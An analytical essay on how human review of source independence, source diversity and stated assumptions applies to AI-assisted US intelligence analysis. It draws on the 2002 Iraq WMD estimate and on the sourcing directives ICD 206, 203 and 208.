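# Requirements for Human Review of Source Diversity and Assumptions in AI-Assisted Intelligence

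## How intelligence analysts check sources and what AI changes

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into assessments that officials can use to decide on foreign policy, defence and security. In the United States this work falls to the Intelligence Community (IC), a group of agencies that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Fingar (2011), in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, counted about a fifth of the community's roughly 100,000 employees as analysts. He had earlier chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's most authoritative estimates.

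AI systems now process a growing share of what analysts read before it reaches them. Analysis is AI-assisted if a system finds, filters, translates or summarises the reports, or drafts part of the assessment. Two long-standing safeguards then need to be re-examined: checking that sources are independent of each other, and checking that the assumptions behind a judgment are stated openly.

### From collected reports to a finished product

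An all-source analyst draws on every kind of material, including reports from human informants, intercepted communications, satellite images, diplomatic cables, and "open source" material such as newspapers and social media. CIA's *Directorate of Analysis (DA)*, a recruitment brochure, describes the task as pulling this material together and assessing what is happening, why, what might come next and what it means for US interests. Other people do most of the collecting, so the analyst seldom meets the informant or listens to the call, and works instead from a report that somebody else wrote, often from a translation.

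Fingar divides the handling of a new report into four tasks. The analyst first evaluates the report by asking whether it contains anything new and whether it corroborates or contradicts earlier reports. The analyst then assesses its reliability and importance, interprets its meaning, and sends it to colleagues and customers with its provenance, the record of where the information began and what happened to it on the way. Because the analyst checks for corroboration in the first task, mistaking a copy for a confirmation carries the error into the other three.

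The analyst then writes a draft. It may be an article for the President's Daily Brief, a daily collection of short assessments for the president and a few senior officials. *Directorate of Analysis*, from CIA, explains that it may also be a memo that answers a specific question or supports a policy meeting. The analyst's managers review the draft. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reproduces an account by Jack Davis, a veteran of CIA's analytic directorate, in which managers approved drafts and the head of analysis then read them and sent some back. Analysts in other agencies may also comment, a step called coordination. Fingar says its purpose is to compare assessments that the agencies developed separately and to reveal disagreements. The agency disseminates the finished analytic product to outside readers only after these steps.

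For this last stage, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". The definition does not specify what the reviewer must examine, so a manager can approve a draft for its logic and prose without opening any of the reports behind it.

Time pressure makes that more likely. Fingar wrote in 2011 that analysts often had days or hours where they once had weeks or months, and that it had long been impossible to read everything on a subject. Agencies want AI tools because they could relieve this pressure. For the same reason, an analyst may rely on them most when there is the least time to check.

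### Independent sources, varied sources and assumptions

ODNI defines a source broadly, as an originator or a discrete parcel of information that contributes to the basis of an analysis. People, documents, databases, tweets and web pages can all be sources. By this definition, a press release and the newspaper article that copies it are two sources, so analysts can learn little about the strength of a judgment by counting the sources behind it.

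Source independence means that two sources did not get their information from each other or from a common origin. Source diversity means that the sources vary in origin, type and means of access. Either can exist without the other, though people often confuse them.

Circular reporting occurs when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst mistakes it for several confirmations. Suppose a foreign ministry falsely announces the closure of a port, and a newspaper prints the announcement. An official who has read the newspaper mentions the closure in a phone call, which a signals agency intercepts. The official also tells a friend, who is an informant and passes the news to a case officer. The analyst now has a press article, an intercept and a human report, which look varied but all come from the same false announcement.

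Suppose instead that case officers interview three dockers separately, and each reports that no ship has tied up for a week. The sources are independent because each relies on personal observation and none has spoken to the others. But they are hardly varied, since all three work on the same quay, and ships may be unloading at another terminal behind the headland. A satellite image could overturn their account, while a fourth docker from the same quay would add little.

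Different outlets in the open press often carry stories with the same origin. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy in a different outlet for 18.9% of them. They regard this as a lower bound because their sample left out most of the collection it was drawn from, including many matching articles. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from titles under one owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, 8 reproduced a press release and 27 were false matches. A reader might recognise agency copy, but shared ownership is harder to see and was nearly as frequent. The paper also distinguishes independence from truth and warns that outlets can collude on a false claim without copying one another, which makes them look independent.

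Analysts have long had checks against such errors. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual, lists circular reporting as a pitfall and gives analysts questions to ask about each report. Was the information first-, second- or third-hand? What changes has anyone made to the data since collection? Does a separate collection discipline, such as signals or imagery, corroborate it? The last question tests diversity, but the port story would pass because an intercept matches the informant's report. The first question would expose the problem if the case officer had asked the informant and recorded the answer. Grading schemes also depend on tracing where information came from. The US Army scale reproduced in the reference article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reserves its top credibility grade for information "confirmed by independent sources",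 so somebody has to establish that the sources are independent before assigning that grade.

The other safeguard concerns key assumptions, which are propositions that the analyst takes as true without direct evidence and on which a judgment depends. ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), refers to assumptions that serve as the "linchpin" of an argument. Fingar gives an example from Iraq. Officials judging a programme that paid local militias to guard oil pipelines were pleased that nobody had attacked one section for more than six weeks. An intelligence analyst then pointed out that this section had not been operating. The count of attacks was right, but the officials had assumed that the pipeline was working. More or better reports about attacks would not have corrected the mistake. The 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons is the best-known case of weak sourcing combined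 with an unexamined assumption.

### What three reports are worth

A small calculation shows how much the independence of reports matters. If an analyst gives a claim a 20% chance of being true before any report arrives, the odds that it is true rather than false are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If each report is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, every independent report multiplies those odds by three.

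| Evidence | Odds, true to false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 3 to 4 | about 43% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 4 | about 69% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 4 | about 87% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 to 4 | about 43% |

Copies of the first report don't change the probability any further, because they would have appeared whether that report was right or wrong. An analyst who treats them as independent reports estimates a probability of 87% when the evidence supports 43%. Under ODNI's analytic standards, 43% is "unlikely" and 87% is "very likely", so the mistake reverses the judgment the policymaker receives.

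Many real sources fall between these extremes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for reports whose errors are normally distributed with equal spread, which is that *k* reports whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5 independent reports. Applied roughly to the example, this would put the probability of the claim at about 57%. The formula also suggests that counting every origin only once can discard information. If one informant makes three reports after visiting the port on three separate days, the reports share that informant's biases but still contain more information than a single report. To weigh them properly, the analyst has to know from their provenance how they are related.

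### Where AI enters the work

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the agency's rules of good analytic practice. The tools would also triage material and flag trends for analysts to review. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis added that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Analysts may therefore use AI at almost every stage of producing a report, and the risk differs by stage.

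The first step is search, and a search system can return only documents that are in its index and that it matches to the query. If the index lacks the regional press, or the system fails to connect two spellings of a port's name, the analyst sees a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. Each filter also has an assumption built into it. Dropping informants with poor records, for example, rests on the assumption that they have nothing useful to report, yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's manual warns that critical information sometimes comes from such people. An analyst who excluded them by hand would know about the choice, but if an engineer made it months earlier as a software setting, it can become a key assumption of the assessment without any analyst having considered it.

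Ranking determines which reports an analyst reads before time runs out. Twenty reprints of one news agency story match the query equally well and can fill the top of the list, while the one local account that contradicts them ranks sixtieth. The search has found that account, but an analyst with an hour to spare probably won't reach it.

AI translation can create a dependence between sources. The manual tells analysts to ask who translated a conversation and whether that person understands slang and technical terms. If one model translates everything, the answer is the same for every report. If that model translates a word for "suspended" as "closed", three witnesses whose original accounts were independent will all appear to say that the port has closed, because the English versions share an error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that three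 AI agents that share a model family, a body of documents or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to.

Summaries remove the details that help a careful reader recognise a copy, such as the agency credit, the dateline and identical phrasing. The sentence "Several outlets report that the port has closed" is true even if every outlet printed the same announcement. Rewording also defeats simple software checks. Metales and colleagues used a text-matching program that failed to link any of 200 articles to the versions a language model had rewritten. A summary may also omit an informant's "I was told", the only evidence that the information was second-hand.

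The AI system that writes the summary may itself treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave language models false claims about invented people. One small model, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims after a single report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, showed no significant rise, and it accepted none of the claims once a note explained that the reports all reprinted one wire story. Stronger models now exist, and analysts often lack the information the note supplied. Still, the result suggests that a capable system can discount copies when it has their provenance, so that provenance is worth recording.

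Drafting combines all of this in fluent prose, which can make an assumption read like an established fact. For example, the sentence "with the port closed, the navy will rely on its southern base" mentions the port's closure only in passing, as if it were already established. An analyst who edits such a draft instead of building the argument may never ask which assumptions it depends on. Ellis's remark about comparing drafts with tradecraft standards suggests a possible remedy, since software can plausibly detect that a draft states no assumptions or cites no source for a claim. It is harder to detect whether two cited reports share an origin, because the draft alone does not contain enough information to tell, and a checker that works from the same summaries as the drafter lacks the same information.

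### Duties, expectations and two questions

Many of the rules that bind American analysts on these matters are in ICDs, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* describes as the DNI's principal means of giving the agencies policy and direction. In these directives, "shall" marks a duty, while "should" marks an expectation from which an analyst or an agency can depart. Under ICD 206, the products it covers "shall" contain source citations, and a citation "should" refer to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who leaves out the citations has broken the directive, while one who cites a reprint when the original was within reach has met the duty to cite but fallen short of good practice. A reviewer who only checks that endnotes are present would miss the second problem.

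The difference matters because a rule can discuss sources, assumptions and human review at length without requiring anyone to trace three reports to their origins. Two questions help to sort such rules. The first is whether the rule requires a person to verify that the sources are independent and varied and that the assumptions are stated. Verification here means more than disclosure. A label marking a paragraph as AI-drafted informs the reader, and an endnote lets someone check the source, but neither shows that anyone has checked it.

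Enforcing that duty before publication requires someone with the authority to hold a product back and a record of the check that this person can inspect. A review months later may improve training, but it comes too late for the official who acted on the original assessment. The directives make allowances when time is short. ODNI directs agencies to apply the analytic standards in a way that suits, among other things, a product's "production timeline", and ICD 206 allows a product to go out in a crisis without its full sourcing, which the agency then has up to 30 days to supply.

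## The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

The sourcing rules that American analysts now follow grew largely out of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's unconventional weapons, issued on 1 October 2002. The estimate, a joint assessment by all the agencies of the US intelligence community, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stocks and no sign that Iraq had tried to resume nuclear weapons work after 1991.

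The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the estimate's claims with the intelligence reports behind them. The WMD Commission, which the president had asked to explain the failure, published its *Case Study* in 2005. Both inquiries blamed the way analysts and collectors had handled their sources and assumptions, and neither found evidence that political pressure had altered the judgments.

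### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because analysts believed Iraq was making them in mobile plants, which inspectors would struggle to find. Nearly all the detail about these plants came from an Iraqi chemical engineer and asylum seeker code-named Curveball, whom the National Security Archive (2007) names as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected human intelligence for the Pentagon and sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

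The foreign service would not let US intelligence question Curveball. Only one American official met him before the war, a Defense Department specialist who came in May 2000 to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The specialist noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason to refuse a meeting. Curveball's account was translated twice, into a European language and then into English, and a CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this led to misunderstandings.

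In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2002, they were citing multiple sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile plants, because three other people had each supplied one report.

| Source | Reports | Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Iraq had several mobile plants, one in production since 1997 | CIA judged it a fabrication and recalled it in May 2004 |
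| Second asylum seeker | 1 | Iraq had transportable production facilities | He recanted in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
| Defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| Fourth source | 1 | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The details remain classified |

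A hundred reports from one man do little more than the first to show whether he is lying. Under the formula for correlated reports in the previous section, a hundred reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, an illustrative figure, are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Still, the volume of reports plainly impressed people. The WMD Commission noticed the same effect in the President's Daily Brief, where a stream of short articles on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all relied on a single source.

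Analysts also thought physical evidence corroborated Curveball's account. Satellite images showed buildings where he had placed them, and UN inspectors had found Iraqi notes from the 1990s about mobile fermentation. But the images showed no mobile plants, and at one site they showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts discounted the wall, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive anyone studying satellite images.

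In December 2002 a manager in the CIA's clandestine service, the branch that handles informants, attacked this reasoning at a heated meeting. She argued that the matching details proved only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned some of what he knew from published material. If he had, the analyst who compared his story with published accounts was checking it against its own source, a mistake known as circular reporting.

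### A fabrication notice without a recall

By the time of the estimate, US intelligence had formally judged only one source a fabricator, the defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress. His first debriefer had suspected that someone had coached him, but the report issued in March 2002 described him as reliable and mentioned that he had passed a polygraph. The report was about mobile research laboratories and did not discuss production, so even if true, it was weak support for Curveball.

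Defense HUMINT issued its fabrication notice two months later but did not recall the original report or attach the notice to it electronically. An analyst who opened the report afterwards saw no warning. The analyst had to remember that a notice existed and that the report came from the man it named, which was not always clear from a report's text. By July 2002 analysts were using his information again. It went into the October estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings where officials checked the speech, but did not realise that the passage on mobile laboratories drew on this defector.

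The doubts about Curveball had also been poorly shared. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. The CIA's weapons analysts saw this warning and kept their confidence in him. The agency did not share its operational reporting on his behaviour with analysts elsewhere. A State Department analyst who worked on the same question told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had never heard Curveball might have a drinking problem. He also said that without Curveball, one could honestly claim only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components.

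### Layering and the assumption underneath

The senators used the term "layering" for another fault, in which analysts base an assessment mainly on earlier judgments and leave out the uncertainty of each. The chemical weapons section is an example. Satellite images from the spring of 2002 showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used when moving chemical weapons. Analysts inferred from the trucks that nearby shipments contained chemical munitions. They then inferred from the shipments that Iraq had resumed production, and from the production that it had added much of a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons within the past year.

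If each of those three inferences had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the whole chain would have had about a 34% chance. The estimate gave readers the final inference without showing how the uncertainty compounded. The first inference was also uncertain, because the same trucks could serve as fire engines, which any ammunition depot needs. US satellites had also more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know the size of the increase, so some of what looked like new activity may only have reflected the additional photographs.

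Analysts also based judgments about one subject on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical programme left, until Curveball's reports reversed that shift. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones as well. A judgment about chemical weapons could therefore depend on Curveball's reports without citing them.

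The estimate rested on the key assumption that Iraq had kept its weapons programmes. Analysts had some reason to believe this. Inspectors had discovered after the 1991 war that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than US analysts had thought, and Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had had a biological weapons programme. But analysts came to treat the hypothesis as true unless evidence overturned it. If a satellite did not find a mobile plant, they took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden it well. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable informant could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

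The assumption also narrowed the range of sources. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and collectors tended to treat them as liars or people without access. Collectors had instructions to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, not whether they existed. Anyone counting sources in late 2002 would have found general agreement, partly because collectors had discounted those who disagreed.

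The estimate did not state that this premise might be false, or that analysts, expecting American troops to face these weapons soon, had leaned towards the worst case. The CIA had been more open in June 2002, when it published a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda with a note at the front describing the paper's approach as "purposefully aggressive".

### Nineteen days

Senators asked for the estimate in early September 2002, ahead of a vote on war. By 12 September, the official in charge had instructions to begin. He circulated a draft on the 23rd, held one all-day meeting with the agencies on the 25th and sent out a second draft on the 26th. The agency heads approved the text on 1 October, and it went to the printer the same day. Such estimates typically take three to six months.

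To save time, the drafters assembled much of the text from papers the agencies had already written. They also skipped the usual review by colleagues and outside experts. The council's vice chairman later defended skipping the review, saying that outsiders would have formed "an amen chorus". They probably would have agreed with the estimate, which is a reason to doubt that an ordinary expert panel would have helped.

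Analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that haste had damaged the estimate's wording. The summary stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, where several analysts would have written "we judge that" it did. A CIA analyst wished the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa had included a caveat. The estimate still said that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to make weapons, although the analysts interviewed did not believe this. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment on drones but did not join the Air Force's dissent, and attributed this to the speed of the process.

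The senators nevertheless concluded that the short deadline caused none of the fundamental flaws, and most of the evidence supports them. Analysts had had Curveball's reports for more than two years, and many said more time would not have changed their main judgments. But the deadline did encourage layering, because drafters who paste in agreed text are unlikely to re-examine the evidence behind it.

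In early October 2002, the United States obtained documents that seemed to record an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The CIA did not examine their authenticity for months, although no deadline prevented it and analysts already doubted the story. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, its staff immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

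### The 2004 Act and its British counterpart

Congress responded before the WMD Commission had finished. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created the post of DNI. Section 1017 requires the director to assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, or "red-teaming", where appropriate. Section 1019 requires a person or office to review finished products regularly. The reviewers ask whether a product describes the quality and reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty properly and separates the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions. They may not help produce what they review. The section lets them recommend improvements but gives them no power to stop publication, and it does not mention source independence.

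ODNI carried these ideas into two directives in 2007, both since revised. The first ICD 203, in June, turned the reviewers' questions into standards for analysts, and the first ICD 206, in October, required source citations. The WMD Commission had found that the intelligence community had no electronic way to trace which products relied on a discredited source, and citations met that need. The commissioners welcomed red teams but thought analysts also had to test alternative explanations against each new piece of evidence.

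Britain's Butler Review, published as *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), gave more attention to the collectors. It found that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which runs Britain's agents abroad, had not properly scrutinised and validated its human sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that checks after the war had thrown doubt on a high proportion of those sources. An article on the British system published by the CIA traces the weakness to SIS's quality-control section, at a time when demand was urgent and resources were limited.

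In the British case, SIS also did not show one report to Brian Jones and his staff, the government's specialists on chemical and biological weapons. Butler's committee observed, in a passage later reproduced in *The Report* of the Iraq Inquiry, that the few people able to judge the SIS report's reliability had therefore never seen it. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, after the chain of sources behind it had been discredited.

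### Would a duty to verify independence have caught the error?

The four sources on mobile laboratories might have passed a narrow check for independence, which people often say somebody should have done. Neither inquiry reported that any of them had copied another, and CIA looked for signs that the Iraqi National Congress had directed Curveball and found none. The sources may instead have had similar motives. Two were asylum seekers, and CIA came to suspect that Curveball had lied to obtain permanent asylum. People who want refuge and know what Western governments fear can invent similar stories separately.

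A broader duty to establish how many original sources were behind the claim, and what was known about each, would have achieved more. It would have removed the known fabricator and left only Curveball and two single reports. CIA's weapons analysts could have done this with the information they had. Analysts in other agencies could not, because they lacked the operational reporting and often could not tell whether two CIA reports came from the same person. They could have met the duty honestly only by writing that they could not verify the sources, which would still have given Powell more information than the phrase "multiple sources" did.

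Someone would also have had to be assigned the duty. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a conduit and left validation to the analysts, who could check whether a story was consistent and plausible but could not question the man telling it. In the autumn of 2002, the foreign service's representative told the CIA division chief who dealt with that service that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the case. The analysts knew how much depended on Curveball and discounted the doubts. The division chief told the WMD Commission that he had warned CIA's deputy director, and then its director, before Powell's speech. The director said that he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball, and the deputy director said that the division chief had never told him Curveball might be a fabricator.

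People did review Curveball's reporting, at a December 2002 meeting whose stated purpose was to settle how CIA judged it. The manager from the clandestine service argued that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The official who had called the meeting regarded that analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the objections in his summary the next day. A rule requiring a person to verify the sources would have changed little if the agency had given the task to the same analyst. The reviewer would have had to be someone with no stake in the existing judgment, access to the collectors' files and the authority to remove the words "multiple sources" from the text.

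## The US sourcing directive, ICD 206

The 2002 estimate did not have to show readers which reports each judgment relied on. ODNI introduced this requirement in October 2007 with the first version of ICD 206. *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, an FAS notice from the time, quotes the directive as mainly calling for "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting behind a product's judgments. In January 2015 ODNI replaced the 2007 version with a five-page text and a glossary.

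The 2015 text of ICD 206 dropped a useful earlier clause, which emptywheel's blog post *John Bolton and the IC's New Sourcing Rules* (2007) reproduces. The clause barred analysts from citing finished assessments as evidence for facts, or as the main basis for a judgment, unless they could not get the original reporting. This addressed the layering that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had criticised. The 2015 text has only a more general expectation that analysts cite the most original source in a suitable form. An earlier assessment is rarely the most original source for a fact, so the new wording should usually lead to the same result. But it no longer explicitly restricts citing finished assessments, and an analyst in a hurry could argue that one is more suitable than a raw intercept.

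The post also describes how one official objected to this kind of tracing before the rule existed. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau had asked for the documents behind published intelligence that John Bolton's office wanted to use in a speech on Cuba. Bolton's deputy, Frederick Fleitz, called the request "an extraordinarily unreasonable thing to ask".

The 2015 text of ICD 206 is probably still in force unamended, though the public evidence is limited. The Federation of American Scientists lists the directive with its 2015 date and no later change, but its index also omits at least two amendments to ICD 203. An archived copy of ODNI's website lists one addition to ICD 206, a supplementary standard on open sources. It also states that all the intelligence community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

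### The four devices

Suppose an analyst writes, "The port has probably been closed since 3 March." ICD 206 gives the analyst four ways to tell the reader what that sentence is based on. The examples below are invented.

| Device | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | Endnote 1: Agency A, report 4471, "Port traffic halted", 5 March, page 2, with its classification | Mandatory |
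| Source descriptor | "A dock worker with direct access, whose earlier reports were accurate but who wants payment" | Mandatory, in the text or the endnote |
| Appended reference citation | A history of the port, listed after the endnotes "for background on earlier strikes" | Optional |
| Source summary statement | "This judgment relies mainly on one dock worker. Two newspapers agree, but both may be repeating the ministry" | Strongly encouraged |

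An analyst must add a source reference citation whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a specific judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on one. The citation is an endnote that identifies the document precisely enough for a reader to find it. ODNI's *Source Citations* describes a machine-readable format for these endnotes and says the format also lets collectors measure how often analysts use their reports. Software could in principle use such endnotes to list every product that cites a recalled report. In 2005, the WMD Commission found that no one could produce such a list.

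However, the required endnote fields describe a document, and none records where the source got its information. For an intelligence report, the "originator" can be the agency that published it. Two endnotes naming the CIA may therefore be based on two informants or on the same one. Analysts outside the agency often could not tell which was true of its reporting on Iraq.

The descriptor gives more detail about the individual source. According to the glossary, it may cover factors such as access, motivation, possible bias, expertise, validation, the age of the information and possible deception. Analysts can write their own descriptors for most publicly available material. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, they must take the descriptor from the report and must indicate and explain any substantial change to it.

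That rule stops analysts from making a source sound better than the collector did, but it can also lead them to repeat the collector's mistakes. Under today's rule, an analyst who copied the Iraqi National Congress defector report's description of him as reliable would have complied with ICD 206. Only an analyst who already knew about the fabrication notice could have changed the description and explained why.

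An appended reference citation is for material that gives context but doesn't support any particular judgment. It must include a short explanation of why the material is cited.

Only the source summary statement addresses the sources as a group. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the source base, say which sources matter most to the key judgments, and identify those that are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". A reader would look here to learn whether three reports amount to three confirmations. ODNI notes that the statement becomes more important as the number of sources grows, yet it remains "strongly encouraged" even for a complex product with a hundred endnotes. The amended ICD 203 repeats that phrase and adds that analysts "should" use the statements, but still does not require them to.

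### Disclosing sources and verifying them

The mandatory parts of ICD 206 concern disclosure. In the earlier example of the false port closure, the analyst has a newspaper article, an intercept and an informant's report. If the analyst writes that the port has closed and adds an endnote for each source, with its originator, identifier, date and descriptor, the report meets the directive's requirements for citing sources even though the claim is false.

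A more careful analyst also follows the expectation to cite the most original source, and replaces the newspaper article with the ministry's announcement. The other two endnotes stay the same, because the intercept is the most original record of the phone call and the informant's report is the most original record of what the informant said. The reader still sees three different kinds of sources, even though all three depend on the same false announcement.

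The informant's descriptor could reveal the problem if the case officer had recorded that the informant heard the news from an official. A source summary statement could also reveal it if the analyst had compared the three accounts before writing one. ICD 206 does not require anyone to make that comparison, nor does it require an analyst with three reports of one kind to look for a different kind.

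ODNI left much of the checking to readers. The directive's stated purpose is to help them make "an informed assessment of the quality and scope of sources", and its sourcing information must let them find and retrieve what the analyst used. It also provides for a system through which readers with the right electronic credentials could open the cited material directly. This is a safeguard when the reader is another analyst with time and access, but a minister or general with ten minutes before a meeting is unlikely to open the cited reports and compare them. Even a diligent reader may retrieve an informant's report without being able to see the operational file that identifies him. Public versions of these products contain no sourcing, because the directive requires agencies to remove it before release.

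### The case for a stronger reading

One can reasonably argue that ICD 206 requires more than this. An analyst cannot honestly describe a source's access without asking whether the source saw the event or heard about it. To cite the most original source, the analyst has to trace a story back through the outlets that repeated it, which would often reveal that several articles share one press release. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a practitioner's guide to the directive, takes "validation", one of the descriptor factors, to mean corroboration by independent sources. It also treats the source summary statement as the place to tell readers whether fifteen sources all draw on the same data. The word "meaningfully" also supports this argument, since a copy does not meaningfully corroborate the original.

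An analyst who did everything ICD 206 encourages, as well as everything it requires, would have to investigate whether the sources were independent. I think a conscientious analyst would read the text this way, but it does not create an enforceable duty. The glossary says that a descriptor's factors "may include" access, bias and the rest, so a descriptor that mentions only the age of the information still qualifies. "Validation" is also a common term in intelligence work for the collectors' own testing of an informant, and the directive does not specify which meaning applies. The rule on original sources is a "should" and applies to each endnote separately, so an analyst can follow it for three endnotes without asking how the three are related.

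One provision of ICD 206 comes close to requiring a check. Analysts must indicate any substantial change to an intelligence source's descriptor, so somebody has to compare the new wording with the old. If an AI system drafting the endnotes shortens "a port official who was told of the closure by a colleague" to "a port official", the reader loses the only sign that the information is second-hand. An analyst who lets that change stand without a note has broken the directive. However, the duty covers only the description of the source, and the analyst would have to open the source report to discover the breach.

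The case for a duty to seek varied sources is weaker. Its best support comes from another directive, ICD 203, which includes the standard that analysis "should be informed by all relevant information available". An analyst who ignored a satellite image would fall short of that standard, but the available information may itself lack variety, as with the three dockers on the same quay.

A later directive can even reduce the variety of sources that readers see. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), or ICD 208, says analysts should use the least classified report when several contain similar information of similar credibility. If an intercept and a newspaper both report that the port has closed, and the analyst thinks them equally credible, the analyst should cite the newspaper. This is sensible because the agency can then share the product more widely. But if the newspaper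 was repeating the ministry and the intercept had caught a harbour pilot describing the scene, the endnote would lead readers to the weaker evidence.

### What a filter leaves out

ICD 206 calls for enough sourcing information to serve its purposes "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". It also forbids analysts to use endnotes or appended references solely to show how widely they searched. As a result, readers can see which sources the analyst used but learn very little from the endnotes and references about those the analyst looked at and set aside.

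These limits made sense when analysts did their own research. Pangea Research points out that a reader given forty footnotes, with no indication of which ones mattered, is no better informed than a reader given none. According to ICD 208, shorter lists also speed up decisions about reusing a product. Analysts also knew roughly what they had left out and could answer a reviewer's questions about it.

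When an AI system filters the sources, the analyst may not know what was left out. Suppose a system searches 4,000 documents about a port and passes 60 to the analyst, who cites eight. The analyst can explain why the other 52 were not cited, but neither the analyst nor the reader knows anything about the remaining 3,940, which might include every article in the local language. The product's eight endnotes can be correct and look the same whether the system discarded duplicates or all the contrary evidence.

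ICD 206 does not prevent an analyst from disclosing how a filter affected the evidence. A source summary statement could report, as a weakness of the source base, that the search covered only English-language material. A note explaining the filter's effect would probably also be allowed as an appended reference, because such references may record the use of an "analytic technique" and are banned only if included "solely" to show the scope of research. But both kinds of disclosure are voluntary. An analyst would also need to know what the filter had done, and ICD 206 does not require anyone to record that.

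A reviewer would learn more from a short account of the search, including how many documents were excluded and why, than from a printed list of all 4,000 titles, which nobody would read. The reviewer could then open a manageable sample of the excluded documents.

### Which products the directive covers

ICD 206 applies to the types of product on a list that ODNI compiles. Each agency nominates its own types every year. To qualify, a type must convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. The glossary also limits the directive to disseminated products that an agency's own analytic component has created. An agency can request an exemption for a listed type.

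ODNI complicated this in 2017 with ICD 208, which requires "all analytic products" to use proper sourcing in accordance with ICD 206 and does not mention a list. This could mean that the citation rules extend to every product meant for outside customers. The phrase "in accordance with ICD 206" could also import that directive's own limits, so that an unlisted product complies without endnotes. The first reading fits the word "all" better, but the second explains why ODNI would keep compiling a list. The two directives do not settle the question, so an agency that wanted to avoid the work could argue that its unlisted products need no endnotes.

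Even on the broader reading, much AI-assisted work falls outside both directives. Analysts circulate internal memos and working drafts, and an error introduced there can be accepted as background by the time someone writes the finished product. An official outside the agency might also directly question an AI system that searches intelligence reports. The answer could read like an assessment, but it would not meet the glossary's definition of a disseminated analytic product, because no analytic component would have written it and no agency would have reviewed it. The official could act on the answer without any of the four devices, unless some other rule applied.

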